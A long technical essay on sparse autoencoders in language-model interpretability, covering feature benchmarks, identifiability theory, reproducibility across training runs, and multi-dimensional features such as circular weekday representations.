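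The latent would fail a test like RAVEL or MIB if we tested it alone. To make the model treat a French passage as English, we would replace the latent's strength with its value from an English passage, which is usually zero. Setting it to zero is the same as ablating it, and we already know that ablating it does nothing.

Researchers sometimes also compare a latent's decoder direction with a direction they have found for the concept by other means. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that this comparison uses only the decoder, while the encoder determines when the latent fires. Our latent could therefore match a known direction for French almost perfectly and still never fire on French.

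A strict operationalist would accept that the latent is a true feature according to sparse probing and not according to RAVEL, and would see nothing more to explain. Most researchers would want to know why the tests give different results. The model might contain information about French at this point without using it. Hu and colleagues describe something similar in human vision, where researchers can read an object's category from activity in many brain areas, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise it.

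The model may instead use the latent but have a backup. If a later layer detects French from either of two directions, ablating one changes nothing, but ablating both might make the model continue in English. Lamsiyah and colleagues give this as a reason not to assume that a component is unused just because the model works without it. RAVEL could still detect the pair, because it can replace several latents at once.

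Even the method used to remove a component can affect how essential it appears. Hu and colleagues cite experiments on zebra finches in which temporarily silencing one brain region disrupted the birds' singing at once, but their singing recovered after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing had disturbed other parts of the brain that depend on the region, which made it look more essential to singing than it was.

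An intervention can also succeed through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and others in which replacing activity along one direction changed a model's answer. The direction combined a part that tracked the concept but had no effect on the output with a part that could affect the output but was normally inactive. The replacement let the first part activate the second, which changed the answer.

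### The case for agreeing on tests

The strongest argument for this view is that shared tests let researchers make progress without agreeing on what a feature is. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the right basic units are "hotly debated", and they designed their benchmark to test single entries, SAE latents, learned directions and non-linear features on the same tasks. Before that, researchers often compared new methods with older ones on ad hoc tests, which made it hard to tell whether the field was improving.

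Benchmarks have already produced some results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods using non-linear functions did substantially better in the second track of a competition based on MIB. In SAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight measures, at least at the usual levels of sparsity, although they were worse than some other designs at reconstruction for a given sparsity. Someone who had looked only at reconstruction and sparsity might have rejected them.

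Chemistry also has a good precedent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lavoisier defined an element as a substance that nobody had yet decomposed further. Chemists could use this definition without knowing what atoms were, and could take a substance off the list of elements once someone broke it down. Similarly, researchers could provisionally call a latent atomic if no current method can split it into meaningful parts. This would at least give them a practical test for the vaguest of Till's three conditions.

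### The main objections and replies

One objection is that people choose the concepts in most of these tests, and a model may not use the same ones. Chanin gives the example of the letter L, which a model might represent with separate features for the capital and the lowercase letter. If half the examples are capitals, a perfect latent for capital L has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5 for "the letter L", so its F1 is 0.67 and it would look like a poor feature. Karvonen and colleagues also acknowledge that tests with labelled concepts cover only a small part of what an SAE has learned.

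Allowing several latents per concept partly solves this problem. It also helps to check whether a different method can find the concept in the same model. In MIB, DAS scored 75% for a city's continent and SAE latents scored 64%, so the model has directions that work better for changing the continent than those the SAE found. This comparison doesn't help when every method fails, as with the carried one in Gemma. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the model may have no such variable, or may represent it non-linearly.

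A more basic objection is that, by Bridgman's rule, SAEBench's eight measures would define eight different kinds of quality. In most SAE designs, a larger dictionary improved scores on automated interpretability and loss recovered but worsened scores on absorption and SCR. Karvonen and colleagues found no level of sparsity that was best on every measure, and they advise against combining the measures into a single score because any choice of weights would be arbitrary. So even someone who accepts all eight measures can't use them to determine which SAE has found more true features.

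Choosing a single test would not settle the question, because people would disagree about which one to choose for the same reasons that they disagree about true features. Cronbach and Meehl offer a better answer, which is that when two tests of the same construct disagree, either test could be faulty or the construct could need dividing. "True feature" may need to be split into separate ideas, such as being easy to describe, being separate from other concepts and being used by the model. Splitting it would make the benchmarks more informative, but would require giving up the hope that they define one thing.

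The third objection is that people will tune their methods to the tests. Someone could train an ordinary classifier for each of the 35 sparse-probing tasks and add the classifiers to any SAE's dictionary as new latents. The sparse-probing score would rise sharply, although the original latents would be unchanged. Non-linear methods carry a related risk, because a flexible enough method could construct a variable instead of finding it in the model.

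Mueller and colleagues guard against some of this by keeping one set of test examples private. In one task, the private examples use names that don't appear in the public ones. They also chose two of their four tasks because interpretability researchers had rarely or never studied them. These precautions make it harder to succeed by memorising examples, but they can't stop someone from tuning a method to the benchmark's concepts.

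This objection is especially awkward for a strict operationalist, who would have to accept the 35 added latents as true features because they pass the test. Anyone who calls this cheating already thinks "true feature" means more than a high score. The strict version of the view therefore seems untenable, and probably few researchers would defend it.

The milder version is more plausible. Later psychologists used temporary operational definitions that they could revise as they learned more. Cronbach and Meehl describe how this worked for temperature. People first judged it by touch, and they trusted thermometers partly because the readings roughly agreed with what they felt. Thermometers then proved more consistent than touch and revealed regularities that touch had missed, such as stable melting points. A theory of moving particles eventually explained why thermometers worked. By then, people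 trusted a thermometer over touch when the two disagreed.

SAE benchmarks could develop in the same way, starting from people's impressions of which latents make sense instead of from touch. The benchmarks would need to reveal regularities that hold across models and methods, and researchers would need a theory that explains the scores. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that building a network of related tests is easier for language models than for people, because researchers can give the same model as many tasks as they want. The same is true of SAEs, and researchers can also test the benchmarks themselves on artificial data with known features or on models with random weights.

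## Whether there is one set of features to find

Two good SAEs trained on the same layer should learn the same features if the hidden-directions view is right, but they might not if the usefulness view is right. Features are identifiable if the data and stated assumptions allow only one set of them, apart from reordering and rescaling. Mathematicians have proved identifiability under strict conditions, and SAE researchers have looked for signs of it by training the same SAE many times.

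### How sparsity can single out a dictionary

Let D be a matrix whose columns are the feature directions, and let z be the list of their strengths on one token. The activation is then x = Dz. But if R is any matrix with an inverse, such as a rotation, it is also true that

x = Dz = (DR)(R⁻¹z)

For any invertible matrix R, the dictionary DR and code R⁻¹z give exactly the same activation as the dictionary D and code z. There are infinitely many choices of R, so perfect reconstruction isn't enough to determine which dictionary is right.

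Sparsity can distinguish between dictionaries that reconstruct activations equally well. Suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and only one is ever present at a time. If we rotate both directions by 45 degrees, they can still reconstruct every activation, but the activation (2, 0) now has the code (1.41, −1.41) instead of (2, 0), so it requires two active latents instead of one. If both features were always present, both dictionaries would require two, and counting active latents wouldn't favour either.

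Even when we know the dictionary, an activation may have more than one sparse code. In the clock-face example, the activation (1.5, 0.87) was the sum of two features, but a single latent pointing at 2 on the clock could also rebuild it. To rule this out, mathematicians require that any two different k-sparse codes, meaning codes with at most k nonzero strengths, give different activations. This is the same as requiring every set of 2k directions to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. If two different k-sparse codes gave the same activation, subtracting one from the other would leave a weighted sum of at most 2k directions that equals zero, so those directions would not be independent.

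This requirement is called the spark condition. It fails in a plane when k is 2, because no three directions in a plane are independent. In a space of 4,096 dimensions with 50 features active at once, it only requires every set of 100 directions to be independent, and randomly chosen directions almost certainly meet it.

### What the theorems require of the data

Once we know the dictionary, the spark condition guarantees that the codes are unique. For the dictionary to be unique as well, the data must be varied enough. Suppose activations have three dimensions and two features are present at a time. All the activations that contain features A and B lie in one plane, and all those that contain A and C lie in another. The two planes cross in a line, which is the direction of A. This only works because A appears with different features.

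Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that if the dictionary meets the spark condition, then k + 1 random activations from every combination of k features are almost certain to have only one sparse description. For 16 features with three present at a time, there are 560 combinations, so 2,240 activations are enough. For 16,384 features with 64 present at a time, there are more than 10¹⁸⁰ combinations. The guarantee therefore can't apply to a real SAE, although the theorem doesn't show that this much data is necessary.

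Other theorems need far less data but assume more. In *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) showed that roughly n log n samples determine the codes when features occur at random and there are n features in n dimensions, which rules out superposition. For learning with an L1 penalty, Gribonval and Schnass showed in *Dictionary Identification* (2009) that with as many features as dimensions, the true dictionary is very likely to be a local optimum, so small changes to it make the loss worse. *On the Local Correctness of L^1 Minimization for Dictionary Learning* (2011) extended this to dictionaries with more features than dimensions. But a loss can have many local optima, and training may end at a different one.

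Recent results for SAEs also depend on assumptions about the data. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows that an SAE's best solution is unique and correct if the true features are extremely sparse, but not in general. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) gives a training method that provably recovers the features if the data follow a particular statistical model.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) make the broadest claim in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K features from a finite list, that these features can occur in every combination with freely varying strengths, and that small sets of feature directions are never close to linearly dependent. Under these assumptions, no other dictionary whose directions meet the same condition can describe every activation using fewer than K directions at a time. A dictionary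 with fewer directions than the original list must sometimes use at least 2K at once.

In one analogy, someone sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person has to describe a tree on its own, which now takes "sidewalktree" and another invented word, "nosidewalk". Having separate words for trees and sidewalks would have been just as easy.

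Real activations probably break several of these assumptions. SAEs leave some error, the number of features present may vary from token to token, and many combinations of features never occur in text. Features that always occur together can't be separated at all. There is also a problem when one feature implies another. Suppose "dog" has the direction (1, 0) and "greyhound" has (0, 1), so an ordinary dog gives (1, 0) and a greyhound, which has both features, gives (1, 1). Three dictionaries can rebuild both activations exactly:

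| "Dog" direction | "Greyhound" direction | Code for an ordinary dog | Code for a greyhound |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | (−1, 1) | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

In the top two rows, the same latents fire on the same animals, so counting active latents can't distinguish the two dictionaries. Peng and colleagues therefore treat such dictionaries as equivalent, although steering a model along the two "greyhound" directions could have different effects. The bottom row shows feature absorption and is the sparsest of the three, even though the top row's dictionary generated the data.

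### A dictionary with one latent for every data point

Gao and colleagues pointed out that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct activations perfectly and still be useless. The same can be true of a finite SAE. If a training set has N activations that all point in different directions, an SAE can have one latent for each activation, with a unit vector in the same direction, and keep only the strongest latent on each token. An activation's dot product with a unit vector is largest when the two point the same way, so the matching latent is always the strongest, and its strength equals the activation's length. L0 is then 1, and the reconstruction error on the training set is zero.

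This SAE explains nothing about the model. A latent's label could only be something like "the 4,000,001st token in the training set". Given new text, the SAE would return whichever stored direction was closest. Peng and colleagues' theorem excludes this case because it requires a finite dictionary to describe every possible activation, and there are infinitely many. In practice, researchers can exclude it by limiting the dictionary's size or by testing on new text.

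### How to measure agreement between dictionaries

The order of the latents in an SAE is arbitrary, so researchers must pair up the latents of two SAEs before comparing them. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the average similarity between paired latents, using the one-to-one pairing that makes this average highest. Similarity is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between two latents' directions. For directions of length one, this is the absolute value of their dot product. Similarity is 1 for directions along the same line and 0 for directions at right angles.

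For example, suppose one SAE has learned the directions a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0, 1), and another has learned b₁ = (0.8, 0.6) and b₂ = (1, 0). The similarities are:

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **a₁** | 0.8 | 1 |
| **a₂** | 0.6 | 0 |

Pairing a₁ with b₁ and a₂ with b₂ gives an average of 0.4. Pairing a₁ with b₂ and a₂ with b₁ gives 0.8, which is higher, so the MCC is 0.8. The pairing must be one-to-one because if we matched each b to its nearest a, both would match a₁ and the average would be 0.9, even though nothing had matched a₂.

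Many studies instead report the share of latents whose match has a similarity of at least 0.7. By that measure, the two dictionaries share only half their latents, because the matches for the other half have a similarity of only 0.6. The same pair of SAEs can therefore have an MCC of 0.8 and a shared fraction of 50%.

### Training the same SAE again

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that set the starting weights. They paired latents across SAEs twice, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same match, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30% of latents were shared between SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, and 42% between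 SAEs with 32,000 latents trained on Pythia-160M.

The difference remained with more seeds. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest partner in another SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of the features the model uses.

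Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, their position paper, argues that agreement between runs can be high and that researchers should routinely measure it. Their TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents reached an MCC of about 0.80 on the residual stream of Pythia-160M. I estimate that two random dictionaries of that size would score about 0.15.

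The latents that fired most often had an average similarity of 0.96, while the rarest had 0.51. A language model that compared written descriptions of paired latents also rated close pairs much more similar in meaning than distant ones.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Song and colleagues report average agreement, while Paulo and Belrose report the share of features above a threshold. Paulo and Belrose also found that agreement falls as SAEs get wider. Song and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest agreement for each design, so their 0.80 is closer to the best achievable agreement than to typical agreement. The studies do disagree about design, since Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than ReLU SAEs and Paulo and Belrose found the reverse.

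The length of training and the amount of data both affect whether separately trained SAEs learn the same features. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (2026) reports that after brief training, reconstruction error can appear to have converged while the similarity between SAEs' decoder directions is still within 1.5% of that expected from random dictionaries. Longer training made the directions more similar, but similarity in when latents fire and what they do lagged behind.

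*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai et al., 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of latents matched the larger run after 5 million tokens, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million. Yet after only 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the larger run's. Good reconstruction is therefore no evidence that an SAE has settled on a particular set of latents.

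Agreement between SAEs can also come from a shared seed. Two runs with the same seed, data and settings should give the same dictionary, whether or not it is correct. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's team that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, which may explain some of the similarity others had found between them. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matching latents have the same position in both SAEs. This would be very unlikely if the runs had started from unrelated weights, so the paper's percentages may overstate how well independent runs would agree.

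### What the unstable latents have in common

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and measured how often each latent reappeared in the other runs. About 52% were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of them, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Unstable latents fired less often and tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents to allow for their lower frequency.

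The unstable latents still lay mostly in the same region of activation space in each run, even though their individual directions differed. We would expect this if each SAE had learned different axes for the same region, as in the example with the rotation R. But by the group's measure, this region has about 60% as many dimensions as the whole space, compared with about 80% for the stable latents, so some overlap between runs is unsurprising.

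To check that this explanation could work, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 directions in a 32-dimensional space, with 20 of the directions lying in a single plane. SAEs reliably found the other 80, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Those 20 directions were real, since the group had used them to build the data, and analyzing examples with only one active unstable latent partly recovered them. The data therefore contained information about them that ordinary SAE training had not used.

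The group also trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights. Most of the stability disappeared, although automated descriptions of the latents could still score well. The stable latents therefore seem to reflect something GPT-2 learned, not just the SAE's training method.

### Comparing SAEs of different sizes

If a layer has one list of features, SAEs of different sizes should find parts of the same list. Feature splitting, as with the base64 latents, makes this doubtful.

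*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether any SAE size gives a "canonical" set of features, defined as unique, complete and atomic. The study used eight SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two from Gemma Scope.

Their test of completeness, called stitching, moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If adding a latent reduces the smaller SAE's error, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error goes up, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Most latents with a similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller GPT-2 SAE reduced the error, so the group used that threshold to identify new latents.

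By this standard, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one SAE were missing from the smaller SAE, which had 768. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and the smaller SAE's reconstructions were noticeably worse wherever it was active. The other latents overlapped with ones in the smaller SAE. By adding the missing latents and swapping in the overlapping ones as replacements, the group could turn one SAE into the next size up, and the reconstruction error fell on average at each stage. Larger SAEs therefore both add missing information and redescribe information the smaller SAE already had.

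Some of the replacements resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, as a latent for blue squares might resemble separate latents for "blue" and "square". To look for such mixtures, Leask and colleagues trained a "meta-SAE" on the 49,152 decoder directions of another SAE instead of on a model's activations. It had 2,304 latents and rebuilt each direction from about four of them. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany, and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-SAE's directions were similar to those of an ordinary SAE of about the same size.

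Leask and colleagues conclude that smaller SAEs are incomplete and that latents in larger ones are often not atomic. The evidence for incompleteness is strong, but it is compatible with a single true list of features, since a small dictionary has to omit some of them. The evidence against atomicity is weaker. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, so much of the Einstein latent may be specific to Einstein. A model might also represent Einstein and other scientists similarly because they are alike, without composing its representation of him from parts. *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, a forum post, acknowledges the remaining error and does not claim that the parts are the true atoms.

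Peng and colleagues offer a way to reconcile feature splitting with a single list of true features. They proved that, under their assumptions, larger dictionaries recover more of the true features, starting with the most common. The guarantee is weak. If frequencies fall with the square of a feature's rank, a dictionary of 10,000 is guaranteed to recover only roughly the 100 most common features. But the result led to predictions that they could test using SAEs with up to 131,072 latents on two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector.

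About 70% of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 latents had a match in all five larger SAEs. Between SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26–59% of the directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal components. Feature splitting also sometimes reversed as SAEs grew. In a small SAE, one latent detected the initial "a" in 96% of the test examples beginning with "ab". In a larger SAE, the corresponding latent detected it in only 24% of them, because "ab" now had its own latent. In the largest SAEs, a general latent for "a" did well again.

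The temporary loss disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use as many active latents as the largest ones. This suggests that splitting can result from requiring too much sparsity. The finding may also be relevant to the results of Leask and colleagues, because their GPT-2 SAEs all had an L0 between 35 and 44, even though the largest had 128 times as many latents as the smallest.

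This is the best evidence so far for a common set of features, but it is incomplete. Around 30% of the directions in the 4,096-latent SAE did not persist, and many directions depended on the training text. Embedding models may also organise information differently from models that generate text one token at a time.

### Similar features in different models

Researchers have found similar latents in different models, which we wouldn't expect if features were only a product of how an SAE happened to be trained. Bricken and colleagues found them in two separately trained models. Lan and others, cited by Ghosh and colleagues, found that the spaces formed by SAE latents were similar across language models. Wang and others, cited by Gerasimov and colleagues, matched latents between models with different architectures.

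This makes it hard to argue that every way of dividing up the activations is equally good. But spaces can be similar without having the same individual directions, as the unstable latents in GPT-2 show. The models may also share features just because they learned from similar text. Peng and colleagues compare this to human languages, nearly all of which have words for things like "river" and "red". That is good evidence that some concepts are natural to name, but not that one dictionary is correct for all languages.

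### What disagreement between runs can show

One explanation for the disagreement is that training is imperfect, and different runs fail to reach a single best dictionary because the loss has many local optima. Paulo and Belrose favour this as the mathematical cause. It fits the finding that agreement rises with longer training. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that runs also agreed more when each latent's encoder weights were tied to its decoder direction. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from many runs, built new SAEs from the most stable ones and trained them briefly. The new SAEs explained almost as much variance as ordinary SAEs, so there are more reproducible dictionaries than the ones a single run usually finds.

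Imperfect training may not explain all the disagreement between runs. In the GPT-2 experiments, the unstable share fell at first but levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion training tokens. Some runs may have reached different dictionaries that are equally good by the SAE's loss. This can happen even when every run has found the true features. In an artificial test by Song and colleagues, SAEs with twice as many latents as there were features had an MCC of 0.95 with the true features but only 0.77 with each other, because the runs had used their spare latents differently.

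The remaining possibility is that, for some of the activations, nothing about the model favours one set of directions over another. Disagreement between SAEs can't show this, because an SAE leaves out most of the information about a model, including how later layers use the activations.

Researchers could help tell these explanations apart by training many SAEs of the same size and sparsity for a long time and comparing their losses on new text. If the runs with the lowest losses agreed with each other much more than the rest did, imperfect training would be the likely cause of the disagreement. If runs with equally low losses still disagreed, researchers could restart one from another's solution. If that brought no improvement, there would probably be several equally good solutions as measured by that loss.

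Researchers would then use the tied dictionaries to predict something the SAEs had not been trained on, such as how the model's output changes when someone alters a latent on an unfamiliar kind of text. If one dictionary kept making better predictions, its features would describe the model better than the others, even though the SAE's loss had not distinguished them. If the dictionaries stayed tied across many such tests, it would become reasonable to think that no further fact settles which is right. A tie would mean little if the tests were too weak to detect a difference, so researchers should first try the tests on a small network built to use known directions within a shared plane.

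## Whether features are single directions at all

Some concepts in language models seem to fill a plane or lie along a curve, but matching SAEs latent by latent assumes that every feature has a single direction. An SAE needs several latents to cover such a concept, and it isn't obvious which of them, if any, is the true feature.

### Seven days on a circle

Suppose a model places the days of the week evenly around a circle of radius one, with Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). Each day needs two coordinates, since Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate. A different axis would separate those two, but no straight line can hold all seven days in order with Sunday next to Monday. On the circle, "two days later" is a rotation of about 103 degrees from any starting day.

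An SAE could reconstruct every day on the circle from four latents pointing right, up, left and down. Tuesday would activate two of them, with strengths of 0.62 and 0.78, and the total strength would average 1.27 per day over the week. With one latent for each day, the total would be 1, so the sparsity penalty favours seven latents over four. (The encoder has to subtract a constant so that the Monday latent stays off on Tuesday and Sunday.) Each of the seven latents has a clear meaning, but none of them represents the day of the week as a whole or shows that Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday. We could say that the model has seven features with one direction each, or one feature with two dimensions.

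### How researchers found the circles

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, proposed a test for whether a multi-dimensional feature can be split into simpler ones. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it into two parts that either vary independently or never occur together. Latitude and longitude are roughly independent, so a feature for location would split into two. The coordinates of the days of the week, which lie on a circle, are not independent, because when the first is 1 the second must be 0. It is less clear whether seven exact points can be split into parts that never occur together, since a line through Tuesday and Sunday already contains two-sevenths of the data. Engels and colleagues measure both conditions by degree, and note that the feature would look more irreducible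 if the model also used the space between the days.

To search for such features, they grouped SAE latents with similar decoder directions, rebuilt activations from one group at a time and looked at the shapes these formed. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, they found circles for days of the week, months and years of the 20th century, and in Mistral 7B they found circles for days and months.

They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 prompts correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. In each model, the researchers found a plane in which the starting days formed a circle, and moved the activation to another day's position on it. They replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all the prompts, so that the model couldn't get the original day from the rest of the activation. In early layers, this changed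 the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt that started with the other day.

The plane therefore contains enough information for the model to identify the starting day. But this doesn't show that the model adds days by rotating the circle. GPT-2 has a similar circle, yet it answered only 8 of the 49 prompts correctly.

### A ring or seven spokes

If the circle is one continuous feature, positions between two days should mean something. Engels and colleagues found some sign of this in Mistral 7B, where "very late on Monday" lay slightly towards Tuesday, as if the position encoded time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this idea, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. Stating a clock time moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases like "very rainy" moved it about as much.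 Pushing a day halfway towards the next one changed the model's predicted hour for a train by less than 0.02 hours, while a push of the same size along a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

As Gupta and colleagues moved an early activation around the circle at constant speed, the model's output also changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly between days. When a prompt expressed doubt between two days, the activation moved towards the centre of the circle instead of towards the other day. The group concludes that the days are seven separate states, each with its own direction from the centre.

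This fits the single-direction view, because a spoke is a direction with a varying strength, and a latent for each day would match the spokes well. The directions are unusual, though, since they share a plane and their order matches the calendar. Gupta and colleagues point out that days are discrete, so a concept such as colour might behave differently. The names of the days in the model's vocabulary also explain part of the stepwise pattern. They also cite Feucht and others, who found that Llama reasons about cyclic concepts with base-10 addition. A model can therefore store days in a circle without using the circle to do the addition.

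### How Claude counts characters

The number of characters in a line of text has far more possible values than the day of the week. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not letters, so it must count the characters in the current line, compare the count with the width of earlier lines and check whether the next word fits.

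A weighted sum of the activation's entries explains 98.5% of the variance in the character count, but the model's representation of the count isn't confined to a single direction. When the group averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve that needed six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance. Ten latents from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE, together covered the curve. One fired at roughly 35–55 characters and another at 45–65, and usually two were active at once.

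Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why one dimension isn't enough to represent the count. First, if 150 counts lay on a straight line, either neighbouring counts would be too close to tell apart or the largest would need enormous activations. Second, the model has to compare the count with the line width. If each were a number along one direction, an attention head could only multiply them, and the product would keep growing without marking the end of the line. If each lies on a curve, a head can rotate one curve to line up with the other at a small offset, and the group found heads that do this. The dot product is then largest when the count is just short of the width.

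Removing the six-dimensional space greatly increased the model's prediction error only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the average for one count with the average for another changed whether the model broke the line. These results are stronger evidence for a multi-dimensional feature than the circle of days, because the researchers also traced how the model uses the shape.

### How SAEs cover a curve

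Covering a curve takes latents that an SAE could otherwise spend on rarer features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, modelled this trade-off. ("Manifold" is the usual term for a smooth curve, surface or higher-dimensional equivalent.) In their model, the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a feature covered by n latents is proportional to n^−β. If β is smaller than α, an SAE with N latents finds a number of features proportional to

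N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so an SAE with 100 times as many latents finds only about 25 times as many features. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features, even though only the most common feature was a manifold.

Real SAEs may avoid this problem. It appeared when every point on an artificial manifold was equally far from the centre. When the distance varied, as it did in the circles that Engels and colleagues found, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra latents after about two per dimension. Michaud and colleagues consider varying distances more realistic but leave the question open.

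An SAE could represent a manifold with a few latents that together span all of it, like the four in the weekday example, or divide it into parts with a latent for each, like the seven. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found that SAEs of five designs on Llama-3.1-8B fell between the two, with many overlapping latents. For calendar years, some latents fired on every tenth year and others tracked the decade. No single latent looked like a feature for "year", but the group as a whole preserved the manifold's shape.

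Researchers who want to find the shape must therefore work out which latents belong together. Bhalla and colleagues could do this by measuring how often latents fired together or excluded each other, but not by comparing their directions. Engels and colleagues had grouped latents by direction, which may be one reason they found few interpretable multi-dimensional features. Bhalla and colleagues describe manifolds as ubiquitous, but most of their examples are concepts like age, temperature and colour, which they chose because they vary continuously. It is unclear what share of a model's features are manifolds.

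### The shapes that SAE designs assume

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that every SAE design builds in an assumption about the shape of concepts. A latent in a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE fires on everything on one side of a flat boundary, so if three concepts lie at 1, 2 and 3 along one line, any latent that fires on the middle one must also fire on one of the others. In a TopK SAE, only the k most active latents fire, so whether one fires depends on the others. This allows more flexible boundaries, but the design assumes that concepts lie at different angles and have the same number of dimensions.

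The group tested these limits on artificial data. In ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, the best latents had an F1 of 1 for a concept that a straight line could separate from the rest, but at most 0.5 for one that no straight line could. In another test, with concepts of between 6 and 126 dimensions, TopK SAEs explained 80% of a concept's variance only when k was larger than the concept's number of dimensions.

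Hindupur and colleagues also built an SAE called SpaDE, whose latents respond to an activation's distance from learned points. It reached an F1 of 1 on both kinds of concept, but it assumes that distance separates concepts, and it can divide them too finely. So two SAEs of the same design may agree partly because they share an assumption.

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, propose that concepts are bounded regions. They studied DINOv2, a vision model, and suggest that each of its activations is a sum of several weighted averages, where the weights in each average are never negative and add up to 1. For example, one average might be close to "rabbit" among a set of typical animals, another to "brown" among colours, and a third to "fluffy" among textures. They call this the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, after the Minkowski sum, which adds regions together in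 this way.

If features are regions rather than directions, steering has natural limits. A direction has no end, so one could always add more "rabbit", but a region has an edge, and pushing an activation past it would produce one that no longer represents an animal. The best argument for regions is that attention produces them, since each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors and the layer adds up the heads' outputs. This argument applies to language models too. The measurements, which come from the vision model DINOv2, are less conclusive. SAE directions overlapped more than the linear representation hypothesis predicts, and the activations within an image formed smooth, low-dimensional sets, but other kinds of curved structure could explain both findings.

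### Words and their grammatical roles

Features may also have internal structure, which could solve the binding problem. A plain sum of word directions is the same for "the actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor". Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose that models combine each word, or "filler", with its position in the sentence, or "role". To do this, one multiplies every number in the word's vector by every number in the role's vector. Let "actor" be (1, 2), "chef" (3, 1), subject (1, 0) and object (0, 1):

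| Sentence | Subject part | Object part | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actor will see the chef | (1, 0, 2, 0) | (0, 3, 0, 1) | (1, 3, 2, 1) |
| The chef will see the actor | (3, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 2) | (3, 1, 1, 2) |

The sums differ, whereas adding the word vectors alone gives (4, 3) both times. Zhang and McCoy trained a small network to predict a model's activations from such sums, using sentences of this form with 77 occupations and five verbs. The network explained over 90% of the variance in the activations for three text-embedding models, and over 60% for three language models.

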